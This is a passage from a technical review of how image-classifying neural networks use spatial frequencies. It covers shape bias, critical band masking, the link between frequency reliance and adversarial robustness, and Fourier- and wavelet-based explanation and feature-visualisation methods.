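| ResNet-50 | Labelled images | 16.7% |
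| BagNets, 9 to 33 pixels | Labelled images | 1.4% to 5.5% |

The best models approached human performance. Accuracy on ordinary photographs does not explain the ranking, since SigLIP and the supervised transformer of the same size both score about 75% on ImageNet. The scores in the table all correspond to multiples of 1/72, because nine categories give 72 ordered pairs, so a difference of a few points is only two or three pairs. The gap between 78% and 24% is far too large for such small differences to matter.

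Local statistics fail because they ignore how the pieces are arranged. Suppose a model computes some function h of each piece, however complicated, and bases its answer on the sum of h over the 16 pieces. Rearranging the pieces does not change the sum, so the model gives the same answer for both arrangements. That answer can be right for at most one of them, and the model's score is zero. This applies to averages of wavelet magnitudes, Gram matrices and counts of object parts, as long as each is computed within the pieces.

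Real networks also process the seams, where different pieces meet in the two arrangements. Doshi and colleagues used BagNets to check whether this reveals the answer. A BagNet's patches straddle the seams, but its score was still near chance. The models also received only the central 224 pixels of each 256-pixel image, which trims the outer pieces differently in the two arrangements, but BagNets could have used that difference too. Local clues up to 33 pixels wide therefore appear to be of little use.

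The results also show that shape bias is a weak measure of how well a network uses the arrangement of parts. Training on stylised images, training against adversarial perturbations and keeping only the strongest activations all raised shape bias considerably, but improved anagram scores little or not at all. Shape bias and anagram scores correlated at 0.64 across all 86 models. A network can learn to classify cue-conflict images by shape by ignoring texture, without getting better at combining distant parts.

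To find out how DINOv2 does so, Doshi and colleagues restricted its attention, the step in which each patch token takes in information from others, in one part of the network at a time. Performance on the anagrams collapsed when tokens could draw only on neighbours up to two steps away, especially when the middle layers were restricted. This neighbourhood is at most 70 pixels wide, about the size of one piece. Performance hardly changed when tokens could draw only on those farther away. The supervised transformer depended less on distant tokens.

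The anagrams in each pair contain the same pieces, but their power spectra only partly match. Rearranging the pieces changes the coarse distribution of light and dark, which changes the amplitudes below about 4 cycles per image, where a single cycle is wider than a piece. In principle, a model could use these differences to tell apart the images in some pairs. Testing the models on anagrams with matched low-frequency amplitudes would show how much of their success depends on these differences.

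## Recognition when frequency bands are masked, removed or emphasised

Two images can differ in frequencies that a network does not use. To find out which frequencies it uses, experimenters damage one band and measure how much recognition suffers. They can cover the band with noise, filter it out or scramble its phases, in either the test or the training images. The experiments show clear differences between people and networks, but it is much less clear what those differences explain.

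### Critical band masking

Harvey Fletcher developed critical band masking for research on hearing, and Solomon and Pelli used it in 1994 to study how people identify letters. Subramanian, Sizikova and colleagues (2023) applied it to photographs in *Spatial-frequency channels, shape bias, and adversarial robustness*, comparing 14 people with 76 networks. They converted 1,100 ImageNet photographs from 16 categories, such as bears, bicycles and clocks, to greyscale. They then reduced the contrast to 20% so that they could add strong noise without pushing pixels beyond black or white.

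The experimenter filters random noise so that only one octave of frequencies remains, then adds it to the photographs at several strengths. The threshold for that band is the noise strength at which accuracy falls to 50%. Subramanian and colleagues measured thresholds for seven bands, centred an octave apart from 1.75 to 112 cycles per image. A low threshold means that even weak noise in the band impairs recognition, which suggests that the observer relies on those frequencies.

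They turned each threshold into a score from 0 to 4. An observer who stayed above 50% at the strongest noise scored 0, a threshold at the strongest noise scored 1, and each halving of the threshold added 1. To the seven scores they fitted the curve

f(x) = A exp(−(x − μ)² / 2σ²),

where x numbers the bands from 0 to 6. The curve's centre frequency is 1.75 × 2^μ cycles per image. Its bandwidth, the width at half its height, is 2σ√(ln 4) octaves. A third property, peak noise sensitivity, comes from the height A.

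The human bandwidth was 1.00 octave, with the peak between 28 and 56 cycles per image. Earlier experiments had found similarly narrow bands for letters and gratings. Every network had a wider band, from 2.30 octaves for a vision transformer to 5.98 for a ResNet-50 with adversarial training. (Adversarial training includes images with small pixel changes computed to make a network err.) Most networks had bands two to four times as wide as the human one, so noise at high and low frequencies that did not affect people made the networks fail.

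The difference is large, but the widths are rough estimates. A curve one octave wide drops to a sixteenth of its peak height one octave from its centre, so the human width depends on the scores in about two bands. The centres of all seven bands span only six octaves, so a width of 5.98 octaves shows little more than that noise harmed recognition in nearly every band.

The width also depends on how sensitive an observer is to noise in general. Suppose one observer scores 1, 2 and 1 in three neighbouring bands and 0 in the rest. A second observer with the same preferences but four times the sensitivity would score 3, 4 and 3 in those bands, and could score up to 2 in the others. The second observer's fitted curve would be wider, even though both observers had the same relative preference for each band. This could explain some of the gap between people and networks.

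A fixed threshold of 50% accuracy causes a related problem, because an observer with 55% accuracy without noise falls to the threshold when very little noise is added. Gavrikov and Keuper (2024), in *Can Biases in ImageNet Models Explain Generalization?*, note that adversarially trained networks do poorly on low-contrast images even before noise is added. In their version of the test, they therefore divide accuracy by the accuracy without noise. They also use all the ImageNet validation images and all 1,000 categories.

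### What the width of the band explains

Subramanian and colleagues found that the three properties of the curve together explained 51% of the variance in shape bias on cue-conflict images across the 76 networks, and bandwidth alone explained 29%. Networks with narrower bands relied more on shape, and people, who have the narrowest band, relied on it most.

The correlation between band width and shape bias across the 76 networks does not show that narrowing a network's band would make it rely on shape. The networks differed in architecture, training data and training method, and these differences could affect both quantities. Those with high shape bias were mainly vision transformers and enlarged convolutional networks, which differ from the rest in many ways besides the width of their band.

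The result for adversarial robustness (accuracy under attack) is weaker still. The three properties explained 66% of its variance, but only among adversarially trained networks, which shared one architecture and were trained at ten strengths, including zero. With ten points, three random predictors would explain a third of the variance on average. The relation was also the opposite of what a comparison with people would suggest, because stronger adversarial training made the networks more robust but their bands wider, and so less like the human band.

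Gavrikov and Keuper controlled for architecture by comparing 48 ResNet-50 networks that differed only in training. They measured each network's critical band, shape bias and accuracy on low-pass and high-pass images, and compared these with its accuracy on several kinds of test, including corrupted photographs, sketches and adversarial attacks. Many correlations from earlier studies disappeared once the architecture was fixed. Others held only among adversarially trained networks or only among the rest, and sometimes the two groups showed opposite trends. Higher shape bias went with lower accuracy on ordinary ImageNet photographs. A preference for high frequencies went with better generalisation, which Gavrikov and Keuper had not expected. No single measure predicted performance on all the tests. These results are correlations, so they cannot rule out that the band matters for a particular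 ability, but they make it unlikely that a narrower band improves performance generally.

### Networks aligned with the human brain

Shao, Ren and colleagues (2026), in *Dissociating spatial frequency reliance from adversarial robustness advantages*, moved from correlation to intervention. They started with networks trained by "neural guidance", in which a network learns both to classify images and to match human brain activity, recorded in scans of people looking at photographs. Each network's second-to-last layer is trained to match one of seven regions along the visual pathway. Guidance from later regions makes a network more robust to adversarial attacks than guidance from early ones. Guidance from random signals, or from brain responses to the wrong images, gives no such benefit.

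Shao and colleagues wanted to know whether these networks are robust because they rely on different frequencies. They measured reliance with adversarial changes rather than masking. They computed successful changes for each network, Fourier-transformed them and recorded what share of the power lay in each band. The size of an adversarial change is limited, so most of its power should lie in the frequencies to which the network is most sensitive.

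Across ten networks (seven with guidance and three controls), they correlated changes in these shares with gains in robustness. Spearman's correlation, which compares rankings, was 0.98 for the human band of 28 to 56 cycles per image, so the two rankings differed only by two swaps between neighbours. The correlation was 0.87 below 3.5 cycles, −0.67 between 7 and 14, and −0.81 between 56 and 112.

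Even a correlation of 0.98 does not establish the cause. The choice of brain region may affect both quantities, since anything that increases steadily along the visual pathway would produce matching rankings. Both measures also come from adversarial attacks, so they are not fully independent.

To test for a cause, Shao and colleagues trained new networks to rely on particular bands. They replaced 30% or 50% of the training images with versions in which only the chosen band kept its structure. For each frequency, let φ be the original phase, φ_r a random phase and M a number between 0 and 1. The new phase is

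φ′ = the angle of [M exp(iφ) + (1 − M) exp(iφ_r)].

The phase is unchanged where M is 1, random where M is 0, and partly scrambled for values in between. All amplitudes stay the same, so the image keeps its contrast in every band but loses the arrangement of light and dark outside the chosen one. This avoids the drop in contrast that ordinary filtering causes.

One mask preserved the human band and another preserved frequencies below 3.5 cycles per image. Two others were based on the Gaussian blurs in earlier studies, which had attributed improved robustness to low frequencies. But those blurs also kept part of the human band. For example, a blur with σ = 1.5 pixels keeps half the amplitude at 28 cycles per image and about 6% at 56.

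| Phases left intact in the altered training images | Robustness compared with ordinary training |
|---|---|
| 28 to 56 cycles per image | Lower, especially with more altered images |
| Below 3.5 cycles | Similar or slightly higher |
| Low frequencies, following a Gaussian blur of 1.5 pixels | Similar or slightly higher |
| Low frequencies, following a mixture of blurs | Similar or slightly higher |
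| Either 28 to 56 or below 3.5, chosen at random for each image | Lower |
| Everything except 28 to 56 | Lower |
| Everything except below 3.5 | Lower still |

The training did increase reliance on the intended bands, so an ineffective manipulation doesn't explain the failure to gain robustness. The effect sizes are also evidence against frequency as the main cause. Neural guidance clearly improved robustness while shifting reliance only slightly, whereas the low-frequency training shifted reliance much further and brought modest gains at best.

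Shao and colleagues suggest that training a network towards a frequency band teaches it which frequencies to use, but not which features to extract from them. To check this, they compared how networks and brain regions group 1,000 images. Most of the networks trained towards a band resembled the brain about as much as an ordinary network did, and far less than the guided networks did. On this view, a shift in frequency reliance is a by-product of learning brain-like features.

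Their experiments used ResNet-18, a small network, and only 50 categories. They also point out that cells in the brain have widely varying frequency preferences, which training a whole network towards one band does not imitate. A network with different tuning built into its individual units might behave differently. The results still rule out, at least for this network, the simple explanation that greater reliance on the human band produces the robustness.

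### Training on filtered and blurred images

Zhang, Luo and colleagues (2023), in *Frequency and Scale Perspectives of Feature Extraction*, removed all frequencies above a cut-off from photographs. They tested two copies of a network, one trained on ordinary photographs and one on filtered photographs, to separate the effect of missing information from that of unfamiliarity with filtered images.

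| Highest frequency kept, cycles per image | Accuracy after ordinary training | Accuracy after training on filtered images |
|---|---|---|
| 105 | 72.8% | 72.9% |
| 85 | 69.4% | 72.5% |
| 65 | 63.1% | 72.1% |
| 45 | 53.1% | 70.6% |

With almost all frequencies present, both networks scored about 73%. When frequencies above 45 cycles were removed, the ordinary network lost 20 points, but the retrained one lost fewer than 3. The ordinary network therefore relies on those frequencies, even though the task can be done almost as well without them. A masking or filtering experiment measures which frequencies one trained network depends on, and another network may reach nearly the same accuracy without them.

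The order in which a network is trained on blurred and sharp images also matters. Human infants see coarse patterns before fine ones. Avberšek, Zeman and Op de Beeck (2021) imitated this in *Training for object recognition with increasing spatial frequency*, using MobileNet, a compact convolutional network. Their four low-pass filters had cut-offs of about 6, 18, 30 and 48 cycles per image, assuming that each image spans 60 degrees of visual angle. One copy of the network was trained only on ordinary photographs. A second started with the most blurred images and moved to sharper ones every 100 epochs. A third followed the same sequence but kept some of the more blurred images at each stage.

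On images with a cut-off of 6 cycles, the first network's accuracy was 0%. The second learned to recognise these blurred images early in training, but its accuracy on them fell to 0% as soon as training moved on to sharper ones. Only the third could still recognise them at the end of training, with 32% accuracy, but its accuracy on ordinary photographs was 51%, compared with 60% for the first.

Avberšek and colleagues also made hybrid images, which combine the frequencies below about 10 cycles from one picture with the frequencies above that from another. The ordinary network's activations distinguished hybrids by their fine content but not their coarse content, while the third network's activations distinguished them by both. On unfiltered images, the three networks' representations did not differ significantly. The experiment did not measure shape bias. Earlier work they cite found that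 training on blurred images raised shape bias, but to well below the human level.

Lu, Thorat and colleagues (2025), in *Adopting a human developmental visual diet yields robust and shape-based AI vision*, obtained much higher shape bias with a fuller imitation of development. Their "developmental visual diet" changes training images in three ways, following data on human vision from birth to the age of 25. Blur decreases as acuity improves, colour gradually becomes stronger, and contrast sensitivity increases. For the last of these, they Fourier-transform each image and set to zero every component whose strength is below

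T = β P (1 − C) / max(t/λ, 1).

Here P is the strength of the strongest component in the image, C is human contrast sensitivity (scaled from 0 to 1) at age t in months, and β and λ are constants. The threshold falls with age, so weaker components gradually return. Lu and colleagues trained ResNet-50s with different combinations of the three changes.

| Changes in the training images | Shape bias |
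|---|---|
| None | 0.34 |
| Acuity | 0.41 |
| Acuity and colour | 0.44 |
| Contrast sensitivity | 0.73 |
| All three | 0.85 |

Each value comes from a single training run, but ordinary variation between runs is too small to explain the difference between 0.41 and 0.73. Contrast sensitivity was also the most important factor in robustness to most kinds of image damage.

The threshold removes weak components at any frequency. Most weak components in a photograph are at high frequencies, but a strong component at 60 cycles from a fence may survive while faint shading at 10 cycles disappears. Lu and colleagues argue that strong low-frequency components carry the overall structure of an object and that weak ones look more like texture. They support this with example images but did not test it separately. Multiplying the components by a sensitivity curve instead of deleting the weak ones gave consistent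 results, so the sharp threshold isn't essential. Some of the benefit may come from just reducing certain frequencies.

When Lu and colleagues shuffled the ages, so that the network saw the same range of changes in random order, shape bias was lower. This does not necessarily contradict the finding that early blur has no lasting effect, because the two studies measured different abilities. Lu and colleagues' networks also trained on altered images for much longer, since contrast sensitivity matures slowly.

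The rise in shape bias did not always reduce accuracy. On a set of 1.5 million images, one version of the diet raised shape bias from 0.34 to 0.70 and accuracy from 63% to 65%. A stronger version raised shape bias to 0.83 but lowered accuracy by 4.3 points. A separate test used pictures of scenes whose parts together form an unrelated shape. The most shape-biased network identified 36% of the shapes, compared with 9% for an ordinary ResNet-50 and 14% for one trained on stylised images. The network also got better at combining distant parts, so it is less likely that the diet merely suppresses texture.

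### Preferred bands vary with category and size

An average over all images can hide large differences between categories. Zhang and colleagues tested low-pass and high-pass filtered photographs of each ImageNet category separately. Most categories became recognisable at low and middle frequencies, but the important band varied considerably between them. Categories that depended on a low, narrow band tended to have higher accuracy. Adding high frequencies reduced accuracy for barn spiders, because the network increasingly misclassified them as harvestmen, a related group of long-legged animals.

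They also enlarged one photograph of a spider and cropped it to the original number of pixels. The network's preferred band moved towards lower frequencies, as one would expect if the network used the same markings in both pictures. A band that describes a category in one collection of photographs may therefore be wrong for a collection taken from closer up.

Wang, Veldhuis and colleagues (2023), in *What do neural networks learn in image classification?*, looked for the frequencies that networks use to recognise each category in a ten-category version of ImageNet. They removed one frequency at a time and ranked the frequencies by how much the network's error increased. They then kept only the top 5% for a category. A network could still recognise images of container ships and Siamese cats from what remained. The frequencies it needed were scattered across the spectrum.

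When Wang and colleagues kept only the ship's frequencies in photographs of other things, the network's answers shifted towards "container ship", and keeping only the cat's frequencies shifted them towards the cat category. The researchers call such a set of frequencies a frequency shortcut, because the network can use it to identify a category without most of the usual evidence. Some shortcuts corresponded to texture and others to shape.

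These preferences depend on the training data. Networks learned to recognise zebras and hummingbirds early. Zebra photographs had unusually strong middle and high frequencies, while hummingbird photographs were weak across almost the whole spectrum. In artificial images, networks first learned whichever category had the most distinctive band, whether that band was low or high. A network's preference for a frequency can therefore depend on the other categories it had to tell apart, as well as on the object's appearance.

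### Needing a band and consisting of it

Masking experiments test whether a network needs a frequency band, which it does if damaging the band changes the network's response. They don't test the much stronger claim that a feature consists of that band, which is true only if the amount of contrast in the band is enough to predict the feature's value for new images.

The human band, 28 to 56 cycles per image, comes from one curve that Subramanian and colleagues fitted to people's answers for all 16 categories. The curve shows that structure in this band is important for recognising objects, but bears and bicycles both have structure there. Someone who knew only how much contrast an image had in the band would have little chance of naming the object. People tell a bear from a bicycle by how the light and dark areas are arranged, which the curve does not describe.

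Phase scrambling changes how contrast is arranged within a frequency band but not how much there is. When Shao and colleagues scrambled only the human band in the training images, the trained networks were less robust. The networks must therefore have been learning something from the arrangement within that band, not just from its amount of contrast.

Frequency shortcuts come closer to supporting the stronger claim, because keeping only a certain set of frequencies pushes the network towards a particular answer even when the image shows a different object. But Wang and colleagues' filter preserves both the amplitudes and the phases of the frequencies it keeps, so a filtered image of a cat may still contain a recognisable outline that the list of frequencies does not describe. To show that the amplitudes were enough, one would have to scramble the phases within the set and get the same answers.

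A network can also use frequency bands in its internal representation. *Deep Psychovisual Image Representations* (Ma, Dai and colleagues, 2026) draws on image-compression methods from the 1990s that preserved the frequencies most visible to people. Its network, PsychoNet, first processes the image with ordinary convolutional layers. Further layers convert the feature maps to complex numbers, and a Fourier transform computes each map's spectrum. The network divides this spectrum into three bands, multiplies each frequency by a learned weight and classifies the image from the result.

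The learned weights selected a few frequencies, especially after training on the full ImageNet set. In maps of the image regions that influenced each band, the lowest band covered the subject broadly and the higher bands covered smaller parts. Individual channels also specialised in different parts. Ma and colleagues conclude that the selected frequencies encode meaningful parts of objects.

However, these are frequencies of feature maps, not of photographs. The highest band covers only about 4 to 7 cycles across a map. The evidence for meaningful parts also comes mainly from example maps, with no measure of how consistently each channel responds to one part. Ma and colleagues acknowledge that aliasing could affect these representations and that their meaning needs further study.

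The accuracy results modestly support dividing the spectrum into bands. One version of PsychoNet scored 79.85% on ImageNet, compared with 79.59% for a ResNet-152 of similar size, but it needed more than twice as much computation. Replacing its three bands with a single filter over the whole spectrum reduced accuracy to 79.27%. The bands help organise the features the network detects, but responses to dogs' ears, elephants' tusks and car wheels already appear in the layers before the Fourier transform, so the channels rather than the bands identify these parts.

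## Explanations computed in Fourier and wavelet coordinates

Explanations in Fourier or wavelet coordinates assign importance to frequencies or scales, whereas most methods for explaining a network's answer mark pixels. A heat map over a photograph of an elephant may highlight the ear, but it does not show whether the network used the ear's outline, its wrinkled skin or its broad grey shading. Assigning importance to frequencies or scales can separate these possibilities.

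### From pixel gradients to frequency gradients

The simplest heat map is a gradient. For each pixel, it gives the rate at which the network's output changes when that pixel's brightness changes slightly. The chain rule converts it to other coordinates. Let z be the image's coefficients in the new coordinates and A the linear transform that rebuilds the pixels from them, so that x = Az. A small change δ in the coefficients changes the pixels by Aδ. If g is the pixel gradient, the output changes by

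g · Aδ = (Aᵀg) · δ,

so the gradient over the coefficients is Aᵀg. (With complex coefficients, Aᵀ also includes complex conjugation.) For a suitably scaled Fourier transform, Aᵀ equals A⁻¹, the transform that turns an image into its coefficients. Krishnamachari and colleagues call this the basis trick: the Fourier transform of the pixel gradient is itself the gradient over the Fourier coefficients. The same holds for orthonormal wavelets. The conversion preserves the gradient's total squared length and can be undone, so it adds no information about the network. It only sorts the same sensitivities by frequency.

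If ĝ is the gradient of the network's error over the Fourier coefficients, their sensitivity profile gives the share of its power in each ring of radius k,

P_k = Σ |ĝ(u, v)|² / total power, summed over frequencies with √(u² + v²) ≈ k,

as an average over 1,000 images. Ordinary ImageNet networks were sensitive to a wide range of frequencies, with a peak in the middle. Adversarial training moved the sensitivity to low frequencies on every dataset. However, a ring of radius k contains about 2πk coefficients, so even a gradient with equal power at every frequency would give a profile that rises with k. A peak at middle frequencies therefore doesn't show that each middle frequency matters more than each low one.

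A network's gradient profile can predict how well it recognises filtered images. Krishnamachari and colleagues trained a ResNet-50 on 25 ImageNet categories with a penalty on gradient power above about 37 cycles per image. When they removed those frequencies from the test images, its accuracy fell from 84.4% to 83.0%, while an ordinary network's fell from 84.6% to 77.2%. But the prediction can fail, because a gradient measures the effect of a very small change and a filter removes a whole band of frequencies. Training on stylised images shifted sensitivity towards lower frequencies, yet Geirhos and colleagues found that low-pass filtering harmed their stylised-image network more than an ordinary one.

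### Importance by scale and position

The Fourier profile discards position. Kasmi, Brunetto and colleagues (2024), in *One Wave To Explain Them All*, apply the same chain-rule step to wavelet coefficients, which retain it. Their method, WAM, starts from the size of the gradient of a category's score f_c over each coefficient. Because single gradients are noisy, they either average over copies of the image with added noise or use integrated gradients,

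(z − z₀) · ∫ ∂f_c/∂z dα, with the gradient taken at z₀ + α(z − z₀) and α running from 0 to 1,

where z₀ is a baseline, often all zeros. These values add up to the difference between the scores for the image and the baseline. Since the wavelet transform is linear, integrated gradients over pixels follow the same path through the same images and have the same total. The wavelet version divides that total by scale as well as by position.

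In the elephant photograph, the trunk and ears mattered at all scales, from fine skin texture through intermediate contours to coarse edges. Fine detail in the background was not needed. A pixel map would mark the trunk and ears but would not separate the contributions of each scale. *Assessment of the Reliablity of a Model's Decision by Generalizing Attribution* (2023) describes an earlier method that obtains a similar breakdown by masking parts of the wavelet transform, but this method needs many altered copies of each image.

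Kasmi and colleagues measured faithfulness with two standard tests. Insertion adds features to an uninformative baseline in order of importance. If the ranking is good, the category's probability rises early and its average is high. Deletion removes features in the same order, so a low average is better. On 1,000 ImageNet images, WAM with integrated gradients scored 0.447 for insertion and 0.049 for deletion. Ordinary integrated gradients scored 0.113 for both, and Grad-CAM, which marks broad regions using a network's last convolutional layer, scored 0.364 and 0.303. Faithfulness is the insertion score minus the deletion score, which is 0.398 for WAM, although the paper lists 0.370.

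The advantage is large, but some of it may come from how efficiently wavelets encode images. A small share of an image's wavelet coefficients can produce a recognisable picture, while the same share of scattered pixels usually can't. If the test inserts coefficients for one method and pixels for another, the score depends on the efficiency of the encoding as well as on how well each method ranks the coefficients or pixels.

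### Keeping as few coefficients as possible

Masking methods look for a small part of the image that is enough to preserve the network's answer. CartoonX, which Kolek, Nguyen and colleagues (2021) introduced in *Cartoon Explanations of Image Classifiers*, gives each wavelet coefficient h a mask value s between 0 and 1 and minimises

E[d(Φ(x), Φ(y))] + λ Σ s, where y is the image rebuilt from s h + (1 − s) v.

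Φ(x) is the network's output, d measures how much the output changes, and v is random noise with the same mean and spread as the image's coefficients at that scale. The second term penalises keeping many coefficients. The method fills the gaps with noise instead of using a generative network, because a generative network might restore an important object from its surroundings and so make the object's coefficients look unnecessary.

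Like image compression, CartoonX keeps a limited number of wavelet coefficients, but it chooses those that best preserve the network's output rather than the picture. The resulting image has smooth areas and a few edges. According to the paper, CartoonX changes the output less than competing methods do while using fewer coefficients.

CartoonX tends to leave blurry areas that are hard to interpret, probably because one coarse coefficient covers a large region but is penalised no more than a fine one. *Explaining Image Classifiers with Multiscale Directional Image Representation* (Kolek, Windesheim and colleagues, 2022) therefore adds a penalty on the total brightness of the explanation image. Its method, ShearletX, also replaces wavelets with shearlets, which are elongated and come in more orientations, so a few can represent a long edge. In a photograph of a child playing a harp, smooth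 pixel masks could not separate the two, but ShearletX kept the harp and removed the child, and the network still recognised the harp.

A mask can also create evidence that the image doesn't contain. Without a smoothness constraint, a pixel mask on a photograph of a barn produced the outline of a second barn that wasn't there. Kolek and colleagues prove that masking shearlet coefficients cannot create edges in an idealised continuous image. As the scale becomes finer, the coefficients shrink slowly at an edge and quickly in smooth areas. The mask multiplies them by numbers between 0 and 1, which cannot make them shrink more slowly, so it cannot turn a smooth area into an edge.

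For digital images, they counted the edges that appeared only in the explanation and divided by the number of edges in the original image. They also divided the share of the category's probability that an explanation retained by the share of the image's information that it retained. On 500 ImageNet photographs, ShearletX created few artificial edges and scored higher than smooth pixel masks on the second measure under all three definitions of information they used. One definition is the total brightness that ShearletX's objective penalises, so that comparison favours ShearletX. ShearletX was about five times slower than smooth pixel masks.

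### High frequencies that come from the architecture

*Saliency Strikes Back* (Muzellec, Fel and colleagues, 2023) traces much of the high-frequency content in gradients to the steps that shrink feature maps, which is a serious objection to reading a feature's frequencies from a gradient. Max-pooling keeps only the largest value in each small block, so when the gradient passes backwards through a 2 by 2 block, one position receives all of it and the other three receive zero. A convolution with a stride of two has a similar effect. If its filter is three points wide, input points alternate between contributing to one output and contributing to two, so the gradient can alternate from point to point even when the image is smooth.

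In a ResNet-50, the share of high frequencies in the gradient jumped at each max-pooling step. An untrained ResNet-50 showed a similar pattern, which cannot come from learned features. Replacing max-pooling with average-pooling, which spreads the gradient evenly over each block, clearly reduced the high frequencies. Removing the high frequencies from the gradient hardly affected how well it predicted the network's response to small changes in the image.

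Their proposed fix, FORGrad, applies a low-pass filter to the gradient before computing the explanation. For each network and explanation method, they chose the cut-off that gave the highest faithfulness on 1,280 images, then tested it on 1,280 others. The table gives results for ResNet-50.

| Explanation method | Faithfulness, original | Faithfulness with FORGrad |
|---|---|---|
| Saliency (plain gradient) | 0.18 | 0.28 |
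| Gradient times input | 0.20 | 0.26 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.23 | 0.37 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.24 | 0.31 |
| Guided backpropagation | 0.31 | 0.35 |
| VarGrad | 0.36 | 0.35 |
| SquareGrad | 0.36 | 0.36 |

Five methods improved, but VarGrad and SquareGrad did not. The effect was weaker in a vision transformer. RISE, which records the network's outputs for many masked images instead of using gradients, still scored highest at 0.41. It took 626 seconds to explain 100 images, compared with under one second for filtered saliency.

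The repair makes heat maps more useful, but it can't be used to determine a feature's true frequency range. The cut-off is chosen to maximise the faithfulness score, and such scores also depend on which frequencies a map contains. Muzellec and colleagues found that μFidelity, another common measure, gives random maps higher scores when they contain more high frequencies.

The objection matters less when gradients are used to measure sensitivity. The network really is sensitive to very small changes in high-frequency patterns, and adversarial attacks exploit this, so these frequencies belong in a sensitivity profile. But they are poor evidence that a unit represents fine detail. Comparisons within one architecture are safer. For example, ordinary and adversarially trained ResNet-50s have the same pooling and strides, so the difference between their profiles must come from training.

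### Searching for an image in Fourier coordinates

Feature visualisation, which starts from random noise and searches for an image that excites a unit, has the same problem with high frequencies. A search over pixels usually ends in fine, meaningless patterns that excite the unit strongly. Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert (2017), in *Feature Visualization*, obtained much clearer pictures by searching over Fourier coefficients, scaled so that all frequencies have equal energy in natural images.

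The scaling is essential. Write each image coefficient as x̂ = w z, where z is the number that the search adjusts and w is the typical amplitude at that frequency. By the chain rule, the gradient over z is w ĝ. A step of size η in z therefore changes the image by

Δx̂ = η w² ĝ.

With w = 1, this is exactly the step that a search over pixels would take, so changing to Fourier coordinates alone would make no difference to plain gradient ascent. If w falls as 1/f, the step at 50 cycles per image is 100 times smaller, relative to the gradient, than at 5 cycles. The search builds coarse structure first, and fine patterns grow only if the gradient consistently favours them. (In practice, Olah and colleagues used an optimiser that also adapts the step for each coefficient.)

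Rescaling does not change which images excite the unit most. Olah and colleagues could not tell whether it only speeds up the search or also leads it to different solutions. The pictures kept improving with many more steps, which suggests the search had not finished. But when they turned off their other constraints, such as shifting and rotating the image slightly between steps, rescaling also seemed to reduce high-frequency patterns.

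This approach worked less well on newer networks. Fel, Boissin and colleagues (2023), in *Unlocking Feature Visualization for Deeper Networks with Magnitude Constrained Optimization*, found that its pictures for a vision transformer contained far more high-frequency energy than photographs do. Their method, MACO, prevents this by fixing the amplitude r at each frequency to its average over ImageNet photographs. Only the phase φ remains free:

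x = F⁻¹(r exp(iφ)),

where F⁻¹ is the inverse Fourier transform. The search can no longer raise the response by adding high-frequency energy. It can only rearrange a fixed amount.

Six classifiers labeled pictures made for three other networks, 500 per network, each designed to excite the output unit for one category. Depending on the pair of networks, the classifiers named the intended category for 48% to 97% of the MACO pictures, compared with 20% to 64% for the earlier Fourier method. In a separate study, 174 people saw two copies of a photograph with different parts covered and judged which would excite a unit more. MACO pictures helped them choose correctly, while pictures from the earlier method gave no significant benefit over seeing none.

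### Pictures that differ only in phase

All MACO pictures have the same amplitudes, meaning the same contrast at each frequency, so the picture for a white shark and the picture for a harp differ only in phase. A classifier that used only the amplitudes would give the same answer for all 500 categories. The success of the six classifiers therefore shows that phase alone can carry enough information to identify most of these categories.

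Local descriptions by frequency are still possible, because the constraint fixes only the total contrast at each frequency over the whole image, and the phases determine where that contrast appears. One set of phases may spread the contrast near 28 cycles per image evenly across the image, while another may concentrate it in a small patch of stripes. The wavelet magnitudes of the two images would differ.

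It also does not show that amplitudes are irrelevant to a unit. MACO gives every picture the average spectrum, so it cannot reveal a preference for an unusual one. A zebra unit, for example, might respond more strongly to an image with extra contrast at the frequency of the stripes. Fel and colleagues acknowledge that an informative picture may need to depart from the spectrum of natural images. They also found that removing MACO's random crops and added noise more than doubled the units' responses but made the pictures less like photographs, so the most natural picture is not the one that excites a unit most. Their scores and human study cover only output units, whose categories are known in advance. For channels in earlier layers, they show example pictures.

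### Displaying evidence and naming a feature

A change of coordinates can keep all the information in an image but make some of it harder to use. *When frequency domain classification is superior to spatial* (Harel, Rosner and colleagues, 2026) reports that image classifiers do considerably worse on frequency data than on pixels, because frequency data lack the local features the classifiers rely on. People have a similar difficulty with a table of Fourier phases, so MACO and the masking methods convert their results back into pictures.

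The viewer then names the feature. In one example from the ShearletX paper, a network mistook some clothes hangers for a crab, and the explanation kept a few edges that together look like a crab. Each edge has a known scale, orientation and position. But moving the hangers would change the list of coefficients, and a photograph of a real crab would give a different list. Naming the feature requires a rule that identifies the right arrangement in all these images, and the coefficients for one photograph do not provide that rule.

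## Animacy and the image statistics that predict it

Animals look different from artefacts, so a unit that responds more to animals may be responding to curved outlines or fur. Image statistics could be related to this response in three ways. They could merely correlate with animacy across photographs. They could be sufficient, so that an image with an animal's statistics but no recognisable animal evokes the same response. Or the response could depend only on those statistics, so that an animal and an artefact with the same statistics evoke the same response. The data support correlation, and they support sufficiency for the broad pattern of response if the statistics include more than the amount of contrast at each frequency. Data from the human brain count against the response depending only on image statistics, while the evidence from networks is mixed.

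### How researchers measure animacy

The simplest measure of a unit's animacy preference is its mean response to images labeled as animals minus its mean response to images labeled as inanimate objects. In people, researchers usually apply this measure to functional MRI (fMRI), which records changes in blood oxygen in voxels, small blocks of tissue that each contain many neurons. In the ventral stream, the chain of visual areas along the underside of the brain, a large region that responds more to animals typically lies next to one that responds more to inanimate objects (Doshi and Konkle, 2023, *Cortical topographic motifs emerge in a self-organized map of object space*).

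A linear decoder is a linear classifier that predicts animacy from the responses of many units or voxels at once. One common score is

d′ = Z(H) − Z(F),

where H is the share of animal images that the decoder labels correctly, F is the share of other images that it mistakes for animals, and Z converts a proportion into standard deviations of a bell curve. With H at 69% and F at 31%, d′ is about 1, and guessing gives 0. A high score means that the responses contain information about animacy, but no single unit need prefer animals.

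Neither measure distinguishes a beetle from a chimpanzee. Researchers can use graded ratings, such as ratings of how much an animal can think and feel, to test whether responses vary continuously or fall into two classes.

Researchers can repeat any of these measurements at each layer of a network, but a separation found in an early layer may not hold for new images. Janini and Cichy (2026), in *Self-supervised learning yields representational signatures of category-selective cortex*, looked for units that prefer faces or scenes in eight ResNet-50s trained on photographs without category labels. They found candidates at all four stages of the network, but only those in the final stage kept their preference on two further sets of images (3.6% of units there for faces and 3.2% for scenes). An untrained network had no units with a stable preference. The early units had presumably responded to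 some low-level property of the first image set, and the same could easily happen with animals and artefacts.

### Frequency and orientation in photographs of living things

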